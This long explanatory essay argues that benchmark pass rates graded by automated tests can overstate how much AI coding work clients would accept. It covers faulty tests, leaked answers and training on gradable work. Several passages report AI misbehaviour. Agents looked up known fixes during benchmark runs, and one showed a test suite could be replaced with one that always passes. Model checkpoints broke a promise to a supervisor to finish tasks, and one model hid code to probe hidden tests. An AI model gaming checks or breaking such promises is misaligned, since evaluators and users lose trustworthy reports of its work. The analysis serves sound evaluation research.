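# Why benchmarks graded by automated tests may overstate what language models can do on open-ended business tasks

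## How AI benchmarks are graded, and the claim that they overstate

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including program code. Examples are OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. A model can only produce text by itself, so to do a job on a computer it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and a budget, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A model that runs in a loop inside a scaffold is called an agent. It can read files, run programs, check the results and try again over many steps.

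A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so researchers can compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. The usual result is a pass rate, the percentage of tasks that a model completed. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cautions against reading a pass rate of, say, 60% as a forecast that the model will do 60% of such jobs properly in real use. Whether METR is right depends largely on what counts as completing a task.

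### One SWE-bench item from start to finish

SWE-bench is one of the best-known programming benchmarks, and most of the evidence on automated grading concerns it or benchmarks derived from it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took the tasks in *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users write an "issue" there to report a fault in a program or request a new feature. Somebody then submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers review it before merging it into the official version.

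The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's automated tests, which are programs that run the code on chosen inputs and report pass or fail. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 items. Each contains a written description of a problem, the project's code before the repair, a human programmer's repair, and the tests that came with it.

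One item comes from Sphinx, a program that turns comments in Python code into documentation pages. Someone reported that a Sphinx extension did not format a section headed "Other Parameters" correctly when a particular setting was on. The report included the code that looked responsible and an example that reproduced the problem.

The researchers gave a model they had trained for such work the issue, some instructions and the relevant files as they stood before the repair, 1,558 lines altogether. They did not give it the human repair or the tests. The model produced a patch, which is a list of lines to delete and lines to add. The patch changed the correct function in the wrong way. The new code behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas the human programmer's code looked up the setting first.

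A program graded the patch without human judgement by applying it to the snapshot and running the tests. One test generated documentation with the setting off and compared it with the expected text. The two differed, so the test failed and the item was marked unresolved. The model got no credit for finding the right function, because SWE-bench gives no partial credit. A patch must pass the tests that the old code failed, as well as a set of older tests (a median of 51 per item) that check whether it has broken the rest of the program.

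The verdict on the Sphinx patch was surely correct. Anyone who had turned the setting off would have found their documentation altered.

Running the code also lets a grader accept a repair that differs from the human one. Another SWE-bench item began with Grosse's bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, about Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's check on new usernames accepted names that ended in a line break, because of a quirk in the symbol that marks the end of a pattern in Python. Grosse proposed replacing the symbols at both ends of the pattern. The programmer who made the repair confirmed that the symbol at the start made no difference and replaced only the one at the end. An agent whose run appears in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) followed Grosse and replaced both. A letter-by-letter comparison with the official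 repair would mark the agent's patch wrong, even though the two behave identically for every username.

Evaluators now let models do far more than the original experiment did. In its current set-up, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI gives the agent the issue, a command line, editing tools and a limit of two million tokens (short chunks of text). The agent can write its own tests and revise its patch before submitting. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the project's later history so that the agent cannot look up the human repair. The scaffold also affects scores a good deal. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a Claude model whose score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

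In 2023, Claude 2, the best model in Jimenez and colleagues' main test, resolved 1.96% of the items. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 items that software engineers screened for clear wording and fair tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score on this subset was 80.9% by February 2026. OpenAI also announced there that it would stop reporting the score because of faulty tests and leaked answers.

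### Who or what does the grading

Benchmark builders can use code, language models or people as graders, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the merits of each. Code-based graders include automated tests, like those in SWE-bench, and checks of a final state. If an agent's task is to book a flight, such a check confirms that the airline's database contains a reservation, whatever the agent says. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's work, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. People can also grade with a rubric, or just decide whether they would accept the work.

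Developers tend to grade with code because it is cheap, fast and repeatable. The same patch gets the same verdict every time if the test environment is stable. A model judge may score the same work differently on two readings, and somebody has to check its verdicts against human ones before trusting them. Experts are slow and expensive. Comparing five versions of a model on 500 tasks, with three attempts at each, requires 7,500 verdicts. At ten minutes each, that would take an expert 1,250 hours, and the developer may want to repeat the comparison the following week.

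Official advice tends to favour automation. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that many questions with slightly weaker automated grading are better than a few graded carefully by people. NIST, the US standards agency, gives similar but more cautious advice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but cannot serve every purpose of evaluation.

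*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that deciding to automate an evaluation pushes evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can readily score. The network, which has ten governmental members, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

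The push towards automated grading can change which tasks enter a benchmark. SWE-bench includes only fixes that came with tests, and the screening for its Verified subset removed issues with vague descriptions. Brand and Denain note that the remaining tasks are mostly small, well-described bugs, about 90% of which an experienced engineer could fix within an hour. Automated grading can also change which qualities of the finished work count towards the score. Tests run the code, but they don't measure whether another programmer could read it. The claim that benchmarks overstate what models can do is most precise when it concerns qualities the tests don't measure, on a fixed set of tasks.

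### The argument in four steps

Business work normally ends in a deliverable, the complete product that a client or employer receives, including its files, format and documentation. Acceptance is the recipient's decision that the deliverable is usable without substantial further work. A false pass occurs when the grader passes work that the recipient would reject, and a false fail occurs when it fails work that the recipient would accept. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

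With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Automated tests check only part of what a recipient needs.
2. Work that passes the tests often fails on the part they leave unchecked.
3. These false passes outnumber the false fails.
4. A pass rate, read as the share of work that a recipient would accept, is therefore too high.

Few people would dispute step 1. Jimenez and colleagues conceded it in the paper that introduced SWE-bench, writing that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable work because code from language models is often less thorough, efficient or readable than code from people. But step 1 alone does not show that benchmarks overstate what models can do, because a partial test would be good enough if agents that did well on the checked part nearly always did well on the rest.

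Step 2 is therefore a claim about how agents perform, and it needs data. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) use the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient score as a measure of something broader without evidence that the two correlate. They collect 28 cases from fields including education, healthcare and software in which, they argue, systems with good scores performed disappointingly in use. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the systems that scored well and then worked well.

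Step 3 does more of the work than one might expect. Suppose an agent hands in 100 pieces of work and 60 pass. Recipients reject 20 of those 60, and would gladly have accepted 5 of the 40 that failed. They would accept 45 in all, so the pass rate is 15 points too high. In general, with everything counted as a share of all the work submitted:

acceptance rate = pass rate − false passes + false fails

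Step 4 follows from step 3 by arithmetic, and if step 3 is false, the conclusion reverses. Showing that there are many false passes is not enough, because there might be even more false fails.

The balance between false passes and false fails also shifts with the score. If a weak agent passes 10 tasks out of 100 and recipients would accept just one in eight of its 90 failures, it has about 11 false fails, so its pass rate is too low even if all 10 passes are false. An agent that passes 80 tasks can have at most 20 false fails, but up to 80 false passes. The same tests could therefore understate the ability of an early model and overstate that of a later one. A finding about step 3 applies to the models in the study and may not hold for their successors.

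Benchmarks can overstate what models can do and still rank them usefully. If recipients accept half of the work that passes, whichever model produced it, halving every score leaves the order unchanged. METR says it is not advising against using benchmarks to compare models. Rankings would be less reliable only if some models produced a much larger share of work that passes but that recipients would reject. That is possible, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

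### Comparing graders on the same work

People often argue that benchmarks overstate what models can do by comparing a high score on one benchmark with a low score on another that looks more like real work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a best pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the best model averaged 65%. Stricter grading appears to have lowered the models' scores by about 15 points.

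The comparison cannot support that conclusion because the tasks and the units of measurement differ, and the models may differ too. Repairing a program is a different job from designing a chart, and models may be worse at charts. OpenAI's figure is the share of tasks passed, while Epoch AI's is the average share of rubric criteria met, and Hong and colleagues count a task that scores 65% as failed. Any of these differences could produce a 15-point gap or hide a much larger one.

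A same-work comparison grades the same outputs twice, once automatically and once by people. Because the tasks, models, scaffolds and finished work are identical, any difference between the two pass rates has to come from the graders. METR applied this design to SWE-bench Verified by asking maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests, and estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of them.

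In this design, reviewers need to see some of the failed work as well as the passed work. Otherwise nobody can count the false fails, and step 3 remains an assumption. Reviewers should not know whether a person or a machine produced the work. They are also inconsistent, so a careful study will mix in work of a known standard, such as human repairs that the project merged years ago, to measure how often they reject it.

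Even a well-run comparison of grades for the same work measures that work only as submitted. A human programmer would normally revise a pull request and resubmit it if reviewers objected. METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not treat its result as a fixed limit on what the models can do.

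## What a passing test establishes

Software engineers have worked since the 1970s on the problem that tests check only part of what a recipient needs. They call it the oracle problem, and their definitions help specify what a passing test shows.

### The test oracle

A test consists of an input and a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether the result is correct. For a program that squares numbers, the input could be 7 and the oracle could be a check that the result is 49.

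*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) formally defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and then observed, and returns true or false. The observation can be the program's answer, how long it ran, what it left in a database or how much power it used. The function is partial, meaning that it returns a result for some records and none for the rest, just as a check on the input 7 returns no result for the input 8.

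They also imagine a perfect oracle, G, which gives the right verdict on every record. D is sound if it never accepts wrong behaviour (D(a) implies G(a)) and complete if it never rejects right behaviour (G(a) implies D(a)). In general an oracle cannot be both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the two possible errors the miss and the false alarm. They correspond to the false pass and the false fail if the recipient's decision is used as G. Barr and colleagues allow this, but point out that it makes correctness subjective.

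Even a test with a sound oracle can pass a faulty program, because a benchmark grades the whole program on a handful of inputs. The program can handle all of them correctly and still fail on an input nobody tried. A pass establishes that the program did what the test writer expected, on the inputs and in the respects the writer chose to check.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right answer is. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 article *On Testing Non-testable Programs* dealt with programs that have no oracle, such as those written to find an unknown answer, and programs whose right answer takes too much effort to work out in practice. Weyuker observed that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, gives the example of a cosine of 4.2, which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Checking that a result is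 in range and that the program doesn't crash takes little effort and catches gross faults, but a program that returned 0.5 for every angle would pass both checks.

### The client, the brief and the tests

Barr and colleagues write that when no automated oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations and customs of the field. In business work that person is usually the client, and the tests leave out much of what the client knows. Clients want many things they would think to mention only after seeing them done wrong. The brief records some of what the client wants, in ordinary prose that Barr and colleagues describe as often "partial and ambiguous". The tests check part of the brief, and sometimes things that are not in it.

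Suppose a British business asks for a function that takes a list price and a percentage discount, and returns the VAT (a sales tax, here 20%) and the total to pay. Informi's *Calculating VAT on discounts* explains the usual method, which is to subtract the trade discount and then charge VAT on what remains. A price of £300 less 15% is £255, so the VAT is £51 and the total is £306.

An agent writes this instead:

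```python
def invoice(price, discount):
    vat = price * 0.20
    total = (price + vat) * (1 - discount)
    return vat, total
```

The developer has three tests, each of which compares the total with a figure worked out by hand.

| List price | Discount | Expected total | Total returned | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | none | £120 | £120 | pass |
| £300 | 15% | £306 | £306 | pass |
| £80 | 25% | £72 | £72 | pass |

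The code is still wrong because it charges VAT on the full price. The second invoice, for £300 with a 15% discount, shows £60 of VAT instead of £51. The total is right because multiplying by 1.2 and then by 0.85 gives the same result as multiplying in the opposite order, so a thousand more tests of the total would also pass, give or take a penny of rounding. A test of the function's other output, the VAT, would catch the mistake.

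Rounding can produce the opposite error. The VAT on an item at £9.99 is £1.998. The ordinary rule, in *VATREC12030* from HMRC, the UK tax authority, rounds this to £2.00. *VATREC12010* allows a trader who invoices other businesses to round down to £1.99, but *VATREC12020* says this is generally not appropriate for retailers. A test that requires £2.00 would therefore fail code that a wholesaler would accept. The brief doesn't mention rounding, and the right choice depends on what sort of business the client runs.

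Other requirements don't affect the numbers the function returns. The next programmer needs to understand how the function calculates the tax. The business needs to be able to change the rate, which is awkward if the agent has typed 0.20 in thirty places instead of storing it in one, but the tests pass either way. The function may also be unsuitable for the business because the brief asked for the wrong thing. If a shop gives out £5 vouchers and the brief asks for a percentage discount, comparing totals won't reveal the mistake.

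An agent can write more tests itself, but it may repeat its own misunderstandings in them. An agent that believes VAT comes before the discount, for example, would write a test that expects £60. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to one large program, grades new features partly with tests written by the agent that wrote the feature. According to its description, a pass then shows only that, in the cases tested, the code and the tests agree and existing behaviour is preserved.

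### Tests written from a business requirement

One remedy would be to have a separate model write the oracle from the client's requirement, without seeing the program. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this on ten real bugs from a Java library. For each bug, they compared the code before and after its repair and described the correct behaviour as a business might, in plain language with some vagueness left in. They wrote an oracle by hand from that description, then gave five models the same description, along with the names needed to make the code run, and asked each for an oracle.

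The models' oracles agreed with the handmade ones in 66% to 89% of test cases, depending on the model. All five models were perfect on a bug about time zones but did badly on one where the program had to count digits to choose a number type. Ma and Eisty had a language model rate how ambiguous each description was, but found no detectable link between ambiguity and accuracy.

This was a pilot study of one library, and the models, which included Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, were far from the best available in 2026, so its figures for them are weak evidence of what models can do now. Its result for the handmade oracles doesn't depend on the models. Those oracles matched the actual program in only 95.8% of cases, even though the people who wrote them had studied the repair. A client's developer, who has no finished repair to consult, would probably lose more accuracy in turning the requirement into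 tests.

### How the two kinds of error add up

The earlier formula linking the pass rate to the acceptance rate comes from sorting the work on a benchmark's N tasks into four groups.

| | Recipient would accept | Recipient would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | a | b (false passes) |
| **Tests fail** | c (false fails) | d |

The pass rate is (a + b)/N and the true acceptance rate is (a + c)/N. Subtracting one from the other removes a, which leaves the error in the score:

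pass rate − true acceptance rate = b/N − c/N

Two hypothetical benchmarks have 100 tasks each. The first has loose tests, like those for the invoice. The second has overly strict tests, which might require an error message to use exact wording that the brief never specified.

| | a | b | c | d | Pass rate | True acceptance rate | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose tests | 52 | 18 | 4 | 26 | 70% | 56% | 14 points too high |
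| Fussy tests | 27 | 3 | 15 | 55 | 30% | 42% | 12 points too low |

A benchmark score can be accurate even when the tests misjudge many individual tasks. If the tests wrongly passed 15 of 100 tasks and wrongly failed another 15, the pass rate would be exactly right, although 30 verdicts would be wrong. That score would be good enough for estimating how much of the work is acceptable, but not for deciding which pieces to use.

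The identity also helps in interpreting the effect of adding tests to a benchmark. Work has to pass every test, so extra tests can lower the score or leave it unchanged but can't raise it, and good work that the old tests rejected stays rejected. The score may fall because the new tests catch false passes or because they create false fails. Suppose tightening the loose tests above lowers the score from 70% to 50%, because all 18 false passes now fail along with 2 pieces of good work. The true acceptance rate is still 56%, so the score has gone from 14 points too high to 6 points too low.

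### What happened when researchers added tests

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that was then the standard programming benchmark. Using a tool called EvalPlus, they asked ChatGPT for awkward inputs, altered those automatically to make many more, and compared each model's output with that of a reference solution. They also removed inputs that the exercise did not allow for, so that correct programs would not fail because of them. The average number of tests per exercise rose from fewer than ten to 764.

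"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" (Liu et al., 2023) added tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming exercises, and GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. In one exercise, ChatGPT had to return the elements that two lists had in common, in sorted order. Its function sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a type of collection that doesn't preserve order. The original tests happened not to expose this error. The study's often-cited fall of "up to 28.9%" is a proportional reduction, not a number of percentage points, and it comes from a measure that counts an exercise as solved if any of 100 attempts passes.

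These results no longer describe leading models, since recent ones score close to 100% on HumanEval. In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology went further and revised all 164 exercises to create HumanEvalNext. They ran ten fairly small open models on all three versions and measured pass@1, the share of exercises a model solves in a single attempt.

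| Version | Average pass@1 of ten models | Drop to HumanEvalNext |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 70.0% | 31.22 points |
| HumanEval with the EvalPlus tests | 58.7% | 19.94 points |
| HumanEvalNext | 38.8% | |

The drops of 31.22% and 19.94% in the study's summary are percentage-point drops to HumanEvalNext from two different starting points. Neither isolates the effect of better tests, because Koohestani and colleagues also corrected the reference solutions, reworded the exercises, removed some of the worked examples and deliberately made the problems harder, so the models had to write new answers. The difference between the first two rows, about 11 points, is a better guide to the effect of extra tests alone. One model also pulled the average down by falling from 87.2% to 11.0%. The median drop from HumanEval was 26 points.

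Koohestani and colleagues then had an agent revise the exercises again. Two reviewers compared its versions with the human ones and, on average, slightly preferred the agent's. Yet the same ten models averaged only about 22% on the agent's versions. Two revisions that the reviewers rated similarly gave scores 17 points apart, so it would be a mistake to treat the score on a stricter benchmark as the true one.

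*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a similar but more recent study of much stronger agents on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers had a model write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote plausible but deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote more tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the existing tests, about one in five failed the new ones. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell from first place to fifth.

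Yu and colleagues checked the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict, because they required details specific to the human-written repair. With those tests corrected, the scores of 30 agents fell by an average of 14.56 points, or 11.22 if the 53 tasks are left out. The number of false passes researchers find evidently depends a good deal on how thoroughly they test. UTBoost, an earlier tool for adding tests, had lowered the same agents' scores by just 0.7 points, and *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports falls of 4.2% to 9.0% for ten repair agents with another tool.

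A client might still accept a patch that fails a stricter test. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a database password to text, which matters only if somebody sets the password as a number. A careful reviewer might ask for the conversion even if a client would never notice it was missing. However, added tests still don't measure readability or suitability, which may partly explain why METR's maintainers would reject a larger share of passing patches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that tests also cannot show whether a model worked out a repair or remembered it.

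### Human programmers rely on tests too

One might object that if passing tests proves so little, this casts as much doubt on human work as on an agent's. Programmers rarely prove that ordinary business software is correct before releasing it. They run tests, and those tests have many gaps. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues planted small faults in Java programs. The programmers' own tests detected 45% of them, and tests whose oracles came from language models detected 43%. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 human-written reference solutions, including a date-checking function that rejected 31 December 1999.

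I think the objection is right about tests but wrong about how people use them.

Human programmers also rely on colleagues to review their code and on users to report faults, which somebody then repairs. Each bug report in SWE-bench is an example of this, describing faulty code that people had merged, that the project's tests didn't catch, and that stayed there until someone noticed. One such fault was in Django's username check, which accepted a line break at the end of a name.

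Yu and colleagues observe that the tests in SWE-bench were originally meant to verify one particular patch, not to distinguish correct from incorrect patches among all those anyone might submit. A maintainer had also reviewed that patch. The benchmark uses the same tests as the only check on work by a different author, whose mistakes may lie where the original programmer had no reason to look.

Agents could benefit from the same safeguards, so it would be unfair to compare an agent's first submission with a human product that has had years of repairs. A fair comparison would judge first submissions from both agents and people, or give the work of both the same review and time in use.

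## Faulty tests, leaked answers and training towards tests

Step 3 of the argument, that false passes outnumber false fails, depends on how good a benchmark's tests are. Researchers who have checked benchmarks task by task have found tests that pass wrong work and tests that fail correct work. Even when the tests are sound, a score can mislead if the model has already seen the answers or its developer trained it heavily on work that tests can grade.

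### Wrong work that passes

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined three agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmer changed while making the repair, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

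They then looked for mistakes that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with the human repair and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. It found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a program that does algebra. A user had reported that creating a point with automatic evaluation off failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. The agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that setting. This removed the false error, but it also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates.

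Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong and that the three agents' scores were a little over 6 points too high. *UTBoost* (2025) had found far less inflation using tests written by GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues used tests written by GPT-5 and found more than twice as much inflation as Wang, Pradel and Liu.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent at the time scored only 45.89%. Scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. They read 100 of the SWE-bench Verified patches that their new tests had rejected. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

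Graders that check a final state have similar problems. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to assess two conditions. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

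Their best-known case is τ-bench, in which an agent plays a customer-service representative. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader records a success if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers scored 35%.

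Zhu and colleagues describe this as an overestimate of 38%. That is right for the empty agent, whose passes were all unearned, but an agent that reads the airline's rules and refuses the request deserves to pass the same tasks. To measure how much the flaw inflates a real agent's score, someone would have to read its conversations and count the passes it got by accident.

They also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent didn't need the password to replace them with a test that always passes.

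### Correct work that fails

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in the audit that led it to abandon SWE-bench Verified. It selected the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

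- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the human repair that a correct patch didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The tests for one task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, are excessively detailed. The task description asks for a diagram tool to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what sort of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human programmer chose and the description never mentions. If an agent wrote a correct solution but gave the function another name, the test file would crash before testing anything. In a SymPy task, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

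About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". An agent that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts wrote a clear problem statement and a list of requirements for each task to avoid vagueness. Within eight months, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

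This time an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. For each flagged task, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inspected the files and ran the tests, and a researcher then decided whether it was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

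Many of the faults would cause correct work to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two. But the engineers judged the tests too weak in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents judged them too weak in 4.1%.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had criticized weak tests the day after OpenAI's original recommendation. Its author used Claude to audit 100 random tasks. One task required a forum program to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another, the tests preserved a bug that made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", so a correct program would fail.

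OpenAI's figures imply that the best model passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Its score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but only 531 are left after removing the 200 that the agents judged broken. Weak tests account for only about 30 of the broken tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. To pass the others, the model had to infer, guess or already know details that the instructions left out or got wrong.

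### Leaked answers

Developers train language models on very large amounts of public text and code. The repairs in SWE-bench come from popular open-source projects, so they also appear in later versions of those projects, in release notes and in online discussions. Developers can easily train a model on an answer without intending to, which researchers call contamination.

OpenAI first noticed signs of leaked answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In a Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

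OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. Each of the three models reproduced the human-written repair, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username repair that followed Grosse's bug report, including the line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for hints.

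OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks affected, so readers can't subtract the effect of contamination from a score. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores both because of the faulty tests and because it concluded that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. The two problems also compound each other, because a model that has memorized the human repair can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

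*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) distinguishes between remembering a particular fix and being unusually familiar with a project. A model's familiarity with Django, for example, would help a firm that uses it. But SWE-bench draws on only twelve well-known projects, so its scores may be a poor guide to how a model would handle a small firm's private code.

Agents can also look up the answer during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an agent read the records of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. Some of those runs might have succeeded anyway, so the better evidence of inflation is that Opus's scores dropped sharply once Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access.

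The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models were copying solutions. After the firm replaced it with a different benchmark, Codex running GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. The new tasks may also have suited Codex better, but leaked solutions can affect rankings as well as scores.

When a model reproduces a leaked answer, its patch is usually good code, because a maintainer has already accepted the same fix. The pass rate may therefore match the acceptance rate on the benchmark's own tasks and still overstate how well the model will do on new ones. Asking people to grade the same patches wouldn't reveal the problem. That requires new tasks or a sealed environment where the model can't look up the answers.

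### Training on work that tests can grade

Developers also use automated tests to train models, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They collect tasks that can be checked automatically, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each task many times, and each attempt receives a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the rewarded attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls the method practical and scalable for maths, code and other structured tasks, but argues that the progress, though real, is often overstated.

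The model gets no reward for anything the check doesn't measure. The faulty invoice function in the previous section got every total right and the VAT wrong. If a developer used tests of the total as rewards, training would reinforce that function as strongly as a correct one.

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) raises the possibility that this kind of training makes models better at work that a program can grade than at work it can't, such as writing good documentation. In that case, people who judged models by their benchmark scores would overestimate their general usefulness even if every test were perfect, because benchmarks mostly contain work that a program can grade.

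METR presents this as a hypothesis and gives reasons why the gap might not last. The agents it observed made decent, though incomplete, progress in areas such as documentation and code quality, so these skills may be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point. Developers could also use model judges to reward work that tests can't grade. METR tested only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it couldn't compare rates of improvement. Yu and colleagues likewise suspect that training on test results encourages patches that handle only the obvious case, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

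There is more direct evidence that this training can change what a model aims for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies "reward-seeking", in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and a model that aims to help the user act identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

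The researchers therefore made graders' and users' preferences conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another, and the second on documents with the preferences swapped. The later versions tended to follow the graders' preference more than the earlier ones did.

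The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs if its documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke the promise in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively.

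The experiment tested unfinished models on a narrow range of tasks, and it measured whose preferences they followed, not how good their work was. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a model would attend to what it expects a grader to check and neglect the rest. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's evaluation of a finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

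### Auditing benchmarks automatically

Reviews like OpenAI's take a lot of expert time, and there are hundreds of benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave the job to agents. One agent gathers each task's instructions, tests, reference answer and software environment. Another looks for faults in three places:

- **Instruction:** the wording is ambiguous, misleading or leaves out something essential.
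- **Environment:** the computer set-up lacks something that the instructions assume.
- **Evaluation:** the tests are too strict, too lenient or aimed at the wrong thing, or the reference answer is wrong.

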